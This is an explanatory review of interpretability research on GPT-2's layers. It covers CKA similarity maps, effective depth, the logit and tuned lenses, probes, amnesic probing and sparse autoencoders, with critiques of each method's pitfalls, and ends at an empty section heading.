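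Removing principal components from a layer's states can make them less useful to a classifier. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested whether similarity measures react when this happens, and whether they stay stable between training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. CKA and CCA often did poorly, while orthogonal Procrustes consistently did well. Kornblith and colleagues had defended CKA's emphasis on large components because these are similar across separately trained networks. This argument is less convincing for GPT-2, since the largest coordinates in its last layer have almost no effect on the prediction.

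A single outlier can also determine the score. Davari and colleagues proved that CKA falls towards a small value if part of the data, even a single point, moves far enough in one direction. They then shifted a trained network's states for one class of images in a direction that did not affect a linear classifier. CKA between the original and shifted states fell to nearly 0, although the classifier sorted over 90% of the images correctly using either set.

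GPT-2 has an outlier like this at the first position. If 99 ordinary tokens have norms of 100 and the first has a norm of 3,000, two middle layers would have a CKA above 0.98 even if the ordinary tokens' states were unrelated. Comparing a middle layer with an early one, where the first position still has an ordinary norm, could give a score close to 0 because the outlier would dominate only the middle layer. The map would then show the middle layers as a sharply defined group because of only one token per text.

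Davari and colleagues also showed that networks with very different CKA maps can perform almost equally well. They retrained an image network to keep its outputs while its map took on a shape they had chosen, such as a Christmas tree or a carrot. When they made all the layers look alike, or as different as possible, accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. Nothing in ordinary training favours such maps, so this result doesn't discredit the map of GPT-2 XL. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures side by side.

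### Effective depth

Gahtan and colleagues condensed the whole CKA map into one number, which they call effective depth. They build it from the average CKA of layers that are a given distance apart, but it works out as 1 divided by the average of all the entries in the map:

$$D = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(H_l, H_m)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $H_l$ contains the states after layer $l$. $D$ is 1 if all layers are identical and $L$ if no two layers have anything in common.

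In the four-token example, the map of states 1 to 3 has three entries of 1 and two each of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. Their average is 2/3, so the effective depth is 1.5. In general, uncorrelated updates of equal size give

$$D = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which stays below 2 however many layers there are. The reference value is 1.85 for a model with GPT-2 Small's 12 blocks and 1.96 for one with GPT-2 XL's 48.

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models, not including GPT-2, on 10,000 passages of web text, averaging the states over each passage. Fifteen were below the reference, by 21% to 44%. Some of the results were:

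| Model | Layers | Reference | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 1.85 | 1.34 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 |

Pythia-160M, the closest match to GPT-2 Small, with the same number of layers and the same width, scores 1.34. Gahtan and colleagues explicitly warn against concluding that it uses only 1.34 of its 12 layers. Even a model whose blocks all did completely different things would score below 2. Only the gap between 1.34 and 1.85 needs an explanation.

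Adjusting the reference for the actual sizes of the updates and for the embeddings that remain in the stream did not close the gap in any model. Also accounting for how similar the updates were to each other brought the reference below the measured value in all sixteen models. Correlated updates therefore account for most of the gap.

Extreme vectors at the first position changed the results considerably. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the first position's vector reaches 310 times the usual norm, the gap from the reference grew from 24% to 41% when the researchers used only the states at the second position. Each of their corrections moved Gemma-3-12B, the only model above the reference, to between 27% and 42% below it. All sixteen models were below the reference when the researchers either scaled every token's state to the same length or removed the largest principal component from each layer.

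The comparison with untrained models is the strongest reason for caution. OLMo-2-7B's effective depth was 3.7% of its number of layers with trained weights and 3.6% with random weights. The difference was at most 1.8 percentage points in any of the models compared. Because effective depth is nearly the same with random weights, it can't measure how well a model uses its layers.

In a 12-layer nanoGPT, a small model of GPT-2's design, Gahtan and colleagues also multiplied the stream by a fixed factor before adding each sublayer's output, so that less of the old state carried over. A factor of 0.75 left the effective depth about the same. Factors of 0.5 and 0.25 raised it from 9% of the number of layers to 12% and 27%. But those models learned little more than how common each character was, so forcing the states to differ more did not make better use of the layers.

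Comparing updates instead of states removes the similarity that comes from carrying old content forward. In Pythia-160M, the average update was about half as long as the state, and the updates of neighbouring layers had an average CKA of 0.65, compared with 0.86 for the states. Unrelated updates would have scored close to 0, so the updates of neighbouring layers arrange the passages in similar ways. The layers could still change individual tokens differently, because these scores come from averages over whole passages.

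## At what depth does the next-token prediction become readable?

GPT-2 computes its prediction by applying an output step to the state after the last block. Applying the same step after every block shows how that prediction forms. In GPT-2 XL, the token finally ranked first is usually among the top candidates by the middle blocks, though some predictions appear there only in the last few blocks. The depth depends on the method, because a decoder trained on the intermediate states can recover predictions much earlier than GPT-2's own output step can.

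### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist described this method in *interpreting GPT* in 2020 and named it the logit lens. It takes the state $x_l$ after block $l$ at one position and passes it through GPT-2's usual output step, which consists of the final LayerNorm, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and the softmax:

$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}_f(x_l)\,W_U\big)$$

The last state is $x_l$ plus all later updates, so $q_l$ is the prediction GPT-2 would make if every block after $l$ added nothing.

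nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 XL with part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Early states gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and later states gave better ones. After "an aut", an early reading was "oreceptor", which later blocks replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the reading changed from "million" to a comma, although the correct word was "billion". The readings converge on GPT-2's final prediction, whether or not it is right.

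Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, repeated the test more systematically on GPT-2 Large and four other models. They read the intermediate predictions at every position in 67 sets of sentences covering different points of grammar. The average KL divergence between the intermediate and final predictions fell at a roughly steady rate with depth.

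Individual predictions can differ a lot from this average. One of nostalgebraist's texts first mentions that "plasma" can mean a state of matter, then continues "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 XL correctly predicts a second "plasma", but the word ranks poorly until the last few blocks. In another example, the text repeats itself in a loop, but even after several rounds, the repetition shows up in the readings only in the upper half of the network.

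### What happens to the input token?

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so decoding state 0 mostly returns the input token. After block 1, the top-ranked token almost never resembles the input. nostalgebraist at first concluded that GPT-2 immediately discards the input and then works with predictions.

The later addendum, which corrected the use of KL divergence, weakened this conclusion. It also tracked the input token's rank in each reading. The rank dropped quickly after state 0, but often only to the hundreds or thousands in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The drop depended on context, and the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed very differently across layers. The first "plasma" kept a strikingly high rank. nostalgebraist guessed that early blocks preserve rare tokens so that later blocks can copy them, but this doesn't fit "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3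 abstract, which were not well preserved.

The token's identity could also still be present when its rank is low. Block 1 could have moved it to directions that have little effect on the unembedding's output but that later attention heads read.

### Why the lens works on GPT-2 and fails on some other models

The logit lens works partly because residual connections tend to keep each coordinate's meaning the same from block to block. nostalgebraist also pointed to weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. One weight of 12 adds 144 to the penalty, while twelve weights of 1 add only 12. Training therefore favours many small changes over one large one.

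These are only tendencies, and other models with residual connections can be much harder to read. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. In BLOOM and the smallest version of OPT, the lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers.

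They also found that the lens can be biased towards certain tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the readings over many texts and compared the result with the average final prediction. The KL divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Such a bias can arise when later blocks add roughly the same vector to every state. Suppose a middle state gives logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "the" and 0 for "dog", and the later blocks always raise the logit for "the" by 3. The lens gives "cat" a probability of 67%, but the final prediction gives "the" 87%. The lens is wrong only because it leaves out this constant, which doesn't depend on the text.

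Belrose and colleagues give two further causes. Rogue dimensions are unevenly distributed across layers, so the final LayerNorm and unembedding may receive unusual values from an earlier state. The directions along which states vary also change gradually with depth.

### The tuned lens

To correct for these problems, Belrose and colleagues trained a translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$:

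$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}_f(x_l A_l + b_l)\,W_U\big)$$

The result is called the tuned lens. The vector $b_l$ can supply the constant missing in the "cat" example, and the matrix $A_l$ can rotate or stretch the state into the form that the output step requires. Training starts with a translator that changes nothing, which makes the lens identical to the ordinary logit lens. It then adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average KL divergence $D(p \,\|\, q_l)$, where $p$ is the model's final prediction. The language model's weights stay the same.

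The translator is trained to match the model's final prediction instead of the word that actually comes next, which keeps it from learning to predict words that the model would miss. The translator is much smaller than a new unembedding. In GPT-2 XL, $A_l$ has 2.56 million entries, while a new unembedding for that layer would have 80 million.

The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in all the model families tested, including GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model in Pythia 410M. They found the directions in a layer's states that most affected the lens and replaced the states' values along each direction with their average. The effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a strong effect on the lens but a weak one on the model. This is good evidence that the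 lens reads information that the model uses in later layers, at least in Pythia 410M.

### Linear shortcuts

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, used a simpler method. They fitted a matrix by linear regression to turn an earlier state directly into the last one:

$$\min_A \sum \lVert x_l A - x_L \rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the number of blocks. For GPT-2 XL, they took one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences for fitting and tested the result on 3,000 more. In the early layers, the top token after the shortcut was

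- GPT-2 XL's final top token in 28% to 45% of cases,
- among its final top five in 52% to 74%, and
- among its final top ten in 62% to 82%.

Up to layer 44, the shortcut matched the final top token more often than the logit lens did, by over 20 percentage points.

When Yom Din and colleagues plotted their results against relative depth, the results for all four GPT-2 sizes largely overlapped. The larger models therefore took more blocks to approach their final predictions. If a typical prediction needed a fixed number of blocks, it would become readable in the 48-block model at a quarter of the relative depth at which it does in the 12-block model.

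Many early predictions are right, but it is hard to tell which, and this limits how much computation the model can save by stopping early. Yom Din and colleagues let GPT-2 Medium stop as soon as the gap between its two most probable tokens was large enough. The model could skip an average of 3.3 of its 24 blocks with the shortcut, and 1.4 with the logit lens, while still matching its full prediction 95% of the time.

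Yom Din and colleagues also replaced individual sublayers of GPT-2 Medium with matrices. The replacement for attention used only the current position, so tokens could not exchange information from some block onwards. Even so, it changed the predictions less than replacing the MLPs or LayerNorms did. They suggest that most predictions get the context they need in early blocks and that late attention matters in more delicate cases. The late retrieval of "plasma" may be one of those cases.

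### Does the trained map supply the answer?

A trained map can add information that the state doesn't contain. State 0 for the token "New" holds only that token and its position, yet a map can learn that "York" often follows. The map's output would then look like an early prediction, although none of GPT-2's blocks had processed the text. The same could happen after block 1 or 2. To find out how much the blocks contribute, researchers would need to compare each layer's result with the result from a map trained on state 0.

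*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* uses the logit lens rather than a trained map because the aim is to measure how close a state already is to one from which the output step can read the answer. A trained map would partly measure what the state will become.

But the logit lens can miss information that is present in another form. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) followed how a model turns "best" into its opposite, "worst". The logit lens showed this only in layers 9 to 11, and its readings of earlier layers looked like noise. A tuned lens showed the first signs six layers earlier and raised the accuracy of readings in the middle of the network from 5–8% to 30–36%.

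A logit lens reading shows that GPT-2's answer is already in the form the model's output uses, whereas a tuned lens reading shows that a linear map can predict the answer from the state, perhaps with help from statistics the map has learned.

### Frequent words as early guesses

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to argue that early layers produce guesses, which later layers refine. They gave GPT-2 XL and three larger models Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at random points, and sorted each layer's top predictions by how common the tokens are. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. About 80% of those early predictions changed by the final layer. GPT-2 XL followed a similar trend.

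Gupta and colleagues interpret the common words as the model's own statistical guesses, made before it has gathered enough context. However, a tuned lens would produce the same pattern if early states contained nothing useful, because it would then minimize its loss by ignoring the state and using $b_l$ to output the average frequency of each token. With the logit lens, most early top predictions were rare tokens, so the common ones appear only after training a map.

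Gupta and colleagues tested for such an artefact in two ways. First, they showed that the tuned lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does. This doesn't rule out an artefact, because a lens that always output the average frequencies would also pass the test. Second, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the training loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. This is stronger evidence, but the lens might have raised the probability of "the" along with that of other common words that have similar unembedding vectors.

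Their evidence for a change partway through the network is more convincing because part of it doesn't use a lens. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with options A to D, and questions about whether a text was positive or negative. According to the tuned lens, the valid options rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network, and the later layers selected among them. GPT-2 XL strongly favoured particular options in the intermediate layers.

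They then copied the state at the answer position of a positive-or-negative question into the same layer while the model processed a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. In GPT-2 XL, the answer changed at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated, but in Llama3-8B the two depths did not match.

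### Do harder predictions need more depth?

Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranked first in the tuned lens output. Words like "the" ranked first by around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. In GPT-2 XL, function words and punctuation also ranked first at earlier layers than content words.

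Early matches on "the" do not establish that predicting it needs less computation. If the lens outputs "the" by default in early layers, it will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is "the".

The results on factual questions are harder to explain this way. When an answer had three tokens, such as "New York City", the first became the top prediction around layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Completing a name is easier than choosing it, so the order fits the idea that easier predictions form earlier. GPT-2 XL showed the same order, but it answered few of these questions correctly, and its result for the first of three tokens is based on only 98 prompts.

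*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* controlled the difficulty more directly, using short stories about families. In a simple story, Michael might have a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth. The model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Harder stories chain up to ten relationships. Every answer is one of 14 single-token words, so the model computes it in one pass through the network.

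In all the pretrained models, including GPT-2, the logit lens gave family words high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Some of the largest models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, began to reach correct answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

GPT-2 was so bad at the task that it could hardly have shown one. The table gives each model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, on the correct answers and on ordinary Wikipedia text. Assigning equal probability to the 14 possible answers would give a perplexity of 14, and only the pretrained XL did better.

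| Model | Stories: pretrained | Stories: attention tuned | Stories: all weights tuned | Wikipedia: pretrained | Wikipedia: attention tuned | Wikipedia: all weights tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 34.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 24.4 | 24.9 | over 1,000 |
| Medium | 25.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 18.4 | over 1,000 |
| Large | 20.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 15.6 | 15.7 | over 1,000 |
| XL | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 14.2 | 14.5 | over 1,000 |

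Fine-tuning on 1,000 stories taught every GPT-2 model the task. When fine-tuning changed only the attention sublayers, through small added matrices, the answers became readable at about the same depth as family words had before fine-tuning, whatever the length of the chain. When it changed all the weights, family words became readable in much earlier layers, and correct answers appeared in later layers for long chains than for short ones, especially in the larger models. But these fully fine-tuned models lost their general ability to predict text, and did worse on chains longer than those they had trained on.

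In models of the same size that learned the same task, the answer became readable at different depths depending on which weights training could change. The difficulty of the question alone therefore doesn't determine that depth. A model that must also predict ordinary text may need its early blocks for other work.

The logit lens can also miss adaptation that happens before the answer is readable. To find where the information about one relationship in a story is at each depth, the researchers changed that relationship, then restored a single state from the original run to see whether the original answer came back. Both fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 Large moved information between tokens over more layers when the chain was longer, even though the logit lens showed no difference for the attention-tuned version. Most pretrained models started moving the information earlier for longer chains,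 but pretrained GPT-2 Large instead gathered it at the last position later.

### Early answers and later blocks

A correct answer can be readable in the middle of the network and then disappear. On the longest family stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers, but only 10% of the time at the final layer, where a blank line often replaced it. This may be partly because the model had learned to expect a different prompt format. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to locate a similar loss in models that count the letters in a word.

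Even when an early answer matches the final one, later blocks may not have used it, because they could have computed the answer again from other information in the stream. *PatchLens* (2026) also describes the reverse case, in which later layers rely on information that never appears as a top token. "Plasma" is an example from GPT-2 XL, since the information needed to copy it must have been somewhere in the network before the word became readable. To test whether a later block uses an early answer, one has to change the state and see how the output responds.

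In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens of news text and recorded the layer at which each of the final top five tokens reached its rank and stayed there. On average, the tokens settled in order of rank, starting with the first. The researchers propose that the model determines the tokens one after another, as separate tasks, but the order in which predictions settle can be misleading.

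But a GPT-2 XL with random weights showed the same order for the first four ranks. A statistical effect could explain much of this. Among many values drawn from a bell curve, the gap between the largest and second largest is on average about twice the gap between the second and third. Small changes in later layers are therefore less likely to displace the top token, even in an untrained network.

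## What information can be decoded from each layer?

The logit lens and similar methods read a state only as a prediction of the next token. To find out what else a state contains, such as a word's part of speech or the kind of task in the prompt, researchers train small classifiers called probes on each layer's states. There are few such results for GPT-2 itself, and some contradict each other. In related models, states from the middle layers are often more useful than those from the last layer. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The same doubt applies to sparse autoencoders, which break states down into thousands of features.

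### How a probe works

A linear probe turns a state $x$ into a probability for each possible label:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(xW + b)$$

Researchers record GPT-2's states for a set of labelled examples and train $W$ and $b$ without changing GPT-2's weights. They measure the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training, and repeat the procedure for every layer. With 17 parts of speech and GPT-2 Small's 768 coordinates, each probe has 13,073 trainable numbers.

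An accuracy of 90% means little without a baseline. One baseline is the share of examples that have the most common label. Another is the accuracy of a probe on state 0, before any block has run. That probe can already label "the" correctly, because "the" is nearly always a determiner.

The number of training examples matters too. With 768 coordinates, a linear probe can split almost any 769 points into two groups in any way, so a probe trained on fewer examples than that can fit them perfectly even if the labels are random.

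### Task type, syntax and word meaning

In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) trained probes to recognise whether a prompt asked for a sentiment judgement, an addition or a factual answer. They averaged the states over all tokens of each synthetic prompt and repeated the training with ten random splits of the data. At the last layer, accuracy was 60% for GPT-2 Small, 73% for GPT-2 Medium and 67% for DistilGPT2, a six-block model that Hugging Face trained to imitate GPT-2 Small. Accuracy rose steadily with depth in Small, while in Medium most of the rise came in the second half of the network.

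These figures deserve little weight. In the layer-by-layer results, Medium reaches close to 90% in its final layers, which contradicts the 73%. The task should also be easy from the words alone, because digits identify an addition. A good probe should therefore do well on state 0, and an accuracy of 60% with three classes suggests a problem with the probe or the data. Averaging over all tokens may be part of the problem, because the average includes the extreme vector at the first position.

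Most of the well-known layer-by-layer work on syntax used BERT. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that parts of speech could be decoded from earlier layers than what a pronoun refers to. BERT sees the words on both sides of a token, while GPT-2 sees only those before it, so the exact depths probably don't carry over to GPT-2, though the order may.

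The most direct evidence about word meaning in GPT-2 Small comes from Timkey and van Schijndel, who compared the model's representations with human ratings. After standardisation, the later layers matched the ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. Lad and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

### Are the middle layers better than the last?

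Many applications sort or search texts by turning each one into a single vector, called an embedding, usually taken from the last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer on 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks from a standard benchmark. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle of the network.

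GPT-2 was not among the models tested. Pythia is the closest to it of those that were, because it is also a stack of transformer blocks trained only to predict the next token. Llama 3 shares that design but is far larger. BERT reads in both directions and Mamba isn't a transformer, so their results show how general the pattern is but add little about GPT-2.

The last layer may do worse because the final layers replace general information about the text with whatever helps predict the next token. Rogue dimensions could also be the cause, since they can distort the distances or angles between vectors that clustering and ranking depend on. Standardising the coordinates might remove the last layer's disadvantage here too, as it did for word similarity.

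Skean and colleagues prefer an explanation based on compression. They measured how evenly the states of a text's tokens spread over directions, using the entropy of the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, where $Z$ has one row per token. In Pythia this entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, which they interpret as the model filtering out unneeded information.

A massive activation at the first position would produce the same drop. For example, if 100 tokens have perpendicular states of norm 100, the entropy is ln(100), or about 4.6. If the first state's norm rises to 3,000, that state accounts for 90% of the total squared norm and the entropy falls to 0.8, even though the other 99 states are as distinct as before. Skean and colleagues found that the drop was strong in the residual stream and mild in the sublayer outputs. This is consistent with the residual stream carrying a large vector from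 block to block, so the drop is weak evidence that the middle layers compress ordinary tokens.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 4 and "run" always a 9, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. No language model has any reason to encode them, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which label. They then computed

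$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates GPT-2. Probes with a hidden layer predicted parts of speech about as accurately as linear ones but were much less selective. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was substantially more selective. Early states identify the word more directly, so a probe can more easily memorise each word's label. The same bias could favour GPT-2's early layers in any test where the word itself largely determines the label.

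The other problem is that a model may encode something and never use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property from the states and seeing whether the predictions got worse. They trained a linear classifier for the property and deleted the direction it relied on. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the new state is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w$$

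If $x$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), removing the component of $x$ along $w$ leaves (0, 4). The researchers then trained a new classifier on what remained and repeated the procedure until no linear classifier could do better than guessing. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

In BERT, how well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions worsened when that property was removed. So even if a highly selective probe's accuracy peaks at some layer, that doesn't establish that the layer uses the property. Removing a property is also an imperfect test, because deleting a direction deletes anything else stored along it, and a later MLP might recover the property from a nonlinear pattern that the linear classifiers missed.

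### GPT-2 XL and the timing of brain responses

Linear maps can also relate GPT-2's layers to human brain activity. Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain corresponds to layered hierarchy of large language models*, used recordings from nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. The patients listened to a 30-minute story, and the researchers ran its transcript through GPT-2 XL. For each of the model's 48 layers, they trained linear regressions to predict brain activity at many times before and after each word began, and noted when the prediction was best.

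In a frontal language region that includes Broca's area, deeper layers best predicted brain activity at later times. The correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best prediction was about 0.85. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the order of GPT-2 XL's layers mirrors the order in which the brain processes a word.

The main objection is that the 48 layers are not independent observations. Neighbouring states are nearly the same, so any gradual change with depth would correlate well with any gradual change over time. Suppose early states mostly reflect the word just heard and late states mostly reflect the next word, while the brain responds to the first slightly before it anticipates the second. The time at which each layer best matches brain activity would then shift smoothly from layer to layer, even if the brain did nothing like the computation in each block. The correlation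 is therefore strong evidence that the model and the brain follow a similar order, but only weak evidence that they perform the same steps.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, usually called features, and rebuilds each state from a few of them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((x - b)W_e + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

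Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty pushes most activations to zero. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the tokens that activate it most.

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released twelve such dictionaries, one for each state from 0 to 11, with about 25,000 features each. One feature for state 2 responds to "President" and raises the probability of presidents' first names. Another, for state 5, responds to short stretches of text that give thanks or apologise. Researchers still use the set, for example in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), which also includes dictionaries for much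 newer models.

The last column shows GPT-2 Small's loss after Bloom replaced one state with its reconstruction. The unmodified model had a loss of 3.3.

| State | Variance explained | Active features per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 50 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.1% | 54 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 3.57 |

The number of active features rises up to state 9, but part of the rise comes from the training method, so it can't all be attributed to GPT-2 adding content to each token. Bloom used the same penalty coefficient $\lambda$ for every layer. A reader, Georg Lang, pointed out that the squared error grows faster than the penalty as states get longer. If states become 8 times longer, the squared error grows 64-fold and the penalty only 8-fold. The later dictionaries were therefore under less pressure to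 be sparse. Even with this advantage, they explained less of the variance than the earlier ones.

The loss increase of 0.27 for state 11 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 24%. By comparison, removing every LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small raised the loss by only 0.067. The dictionary for state 11 explains more variance than the one for state 10 but harms the predictions more, so variance explained is a poor guide to how well a reconstruction preserves the predictions. Rogue dimensions could be one reason, since they contribute a lot of variance but hardly affect the output. These losses hold only for texts of up to 128 tokens, the length used to train the dictionaries. Other researchers found much larger errors on longer texts.

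In July 2024, Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting just one of the best dictionaries of the time typically made a model as bad at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing features through several layers requires several dictionaries at once, which could make predictions even worse. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that converting such losses into computing power is hard to do reliably, and that dictionaries may be useful anyway.

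### Which features persist from layer to layer?

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used Bloom's dictionaries to follow features through GPT-2 Small. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated each feature's activations with those of every feature in the next layer. They treated two features as the same feature passed on if their correlation was at least 0.95.

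By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in the later layers. Some features persist, such as one for the word "panic" that continues from state 0 to state 5 with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. Others look like combinations of earlier features. A feature for Estonia in state 2 is active almost only when two features in state 1 are active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Features can also become more specialised, as when one for "evidence" in courts, economics and science is followed by one for evidence in court.

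The high turnover depends heavily on the correlation threshold of 0.95. A feature for long number sequences in layer 8 and one for phone numbers in layer 9 have a correlation of 0.82, so they count as one disappearance and one appearance. Balcells and colleagues chose the threshold by comparing GPT-3.5's descriptions of pairs of features and judging whether they meant the same thing. Some of those descriptions were wrong. GPT-3.5 described one feature as being about padding or cushioning when it simply responded to "pad" and "pads". Errors like this make matching features look different and could have led them to set the threshold too high.

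A feature might also seem to vanish because the next dictionary failed to include it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing direction in the next dictionary's reconstruction error and found no sign of it. They suggest that such features split or merge. In another test, they set one feature to zero and measured the change in a feature of the next layer. Pairs with higher correlations showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak, so the matches only roughly indicate which features affect which.

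Training one dictionary on all layers together avoids the matching problem. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues) did this mainly for Pythia, but also for GPT-2 Small. The dictionary could use only the 32 strongest features for each state. Most features were active at several layers across 10 million tokens, but at only one layer within a single prompt, and that layer could differ from prompt to prompt. For a given token, a feature's spread over layers was only about 1% to 10% of its spread over all tokens.

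This is surprising in a residual stream, but the limit of 32 features may explain it. A feature can drop out of the strongest 32 and seem to switch off just because the rest of the stream has grown, although its content is still there. The reconstruction also raised GPT-2 Small's loss by 0.76, even though it left only 9.3% of the variance unexplained.

The sublayers' outputs show more directly what each block adds. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small's attention outputs and inspected the main features of each head. In blocks 1 to 4, these features mostly responded to single tokens or pairs of tokens. Features for more complex grammar appeared from block 5, and blocks 8 and 9 had groups of features for reasoning and justification, or for relationships of time and distance. In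 the last blocks, the main features were again largely simple and syntactic. Simple features occurred at every depth, so the trend is in the mix of features each block adds, and it depends on how the researchers interpreted those features.

### Does the dictionary describe GPT-2 or the training method?

The sparsity penalty can lead the dictionary to include features that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model stores "red" and "square" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, so the state for a red square is (1, 1). Using both features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A third feature that points along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the same state with an activation of 1.41, which adds only 1.41. If red squares are common, training may add this third feature to the dictionary.

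Some of the turnover between GPT-2's layers could also be due to chance, because each of Bloom's dictionaries came from a separate training run. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights, and only about 30% of the features were shared (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). To measure this effect in GPT-2 Small, one could match two dictionaries trained on the same state and subtract their mismatch from the turnover between layers.

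Applying one dictionary to several layers takes this source of chance away. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reports such a test, with a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and the same tokens at other layers:

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | 77% | 47% | 30% | 14% | 25% | 138% |

At layer 10, the reconstruction was worse than using the average state for every token. One feature that was active on 1% to 3% of tokens at layer 8 was active on 84% to 99% of them at layer 10. So the states change in ways that affect the dictionary, but not necessarily in content. If later blocks add roughly the same vector to every token, or lengthen all states, a feature can cross its fixed threshold on every token without any token gaining new information. The tuned lens corrects a similar shift with its constant vector.

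Many of the dictionaries' features respond to recognisable things, such as "panic" or apologies, that nobody specified in training. The dictionaries are therefore good evidence that GPT-2's states contain this information. They are much weaker evidence of how many separate pieces of information a state contains, or of the exact layer at which one appears or disappears.

### Descriptions in words

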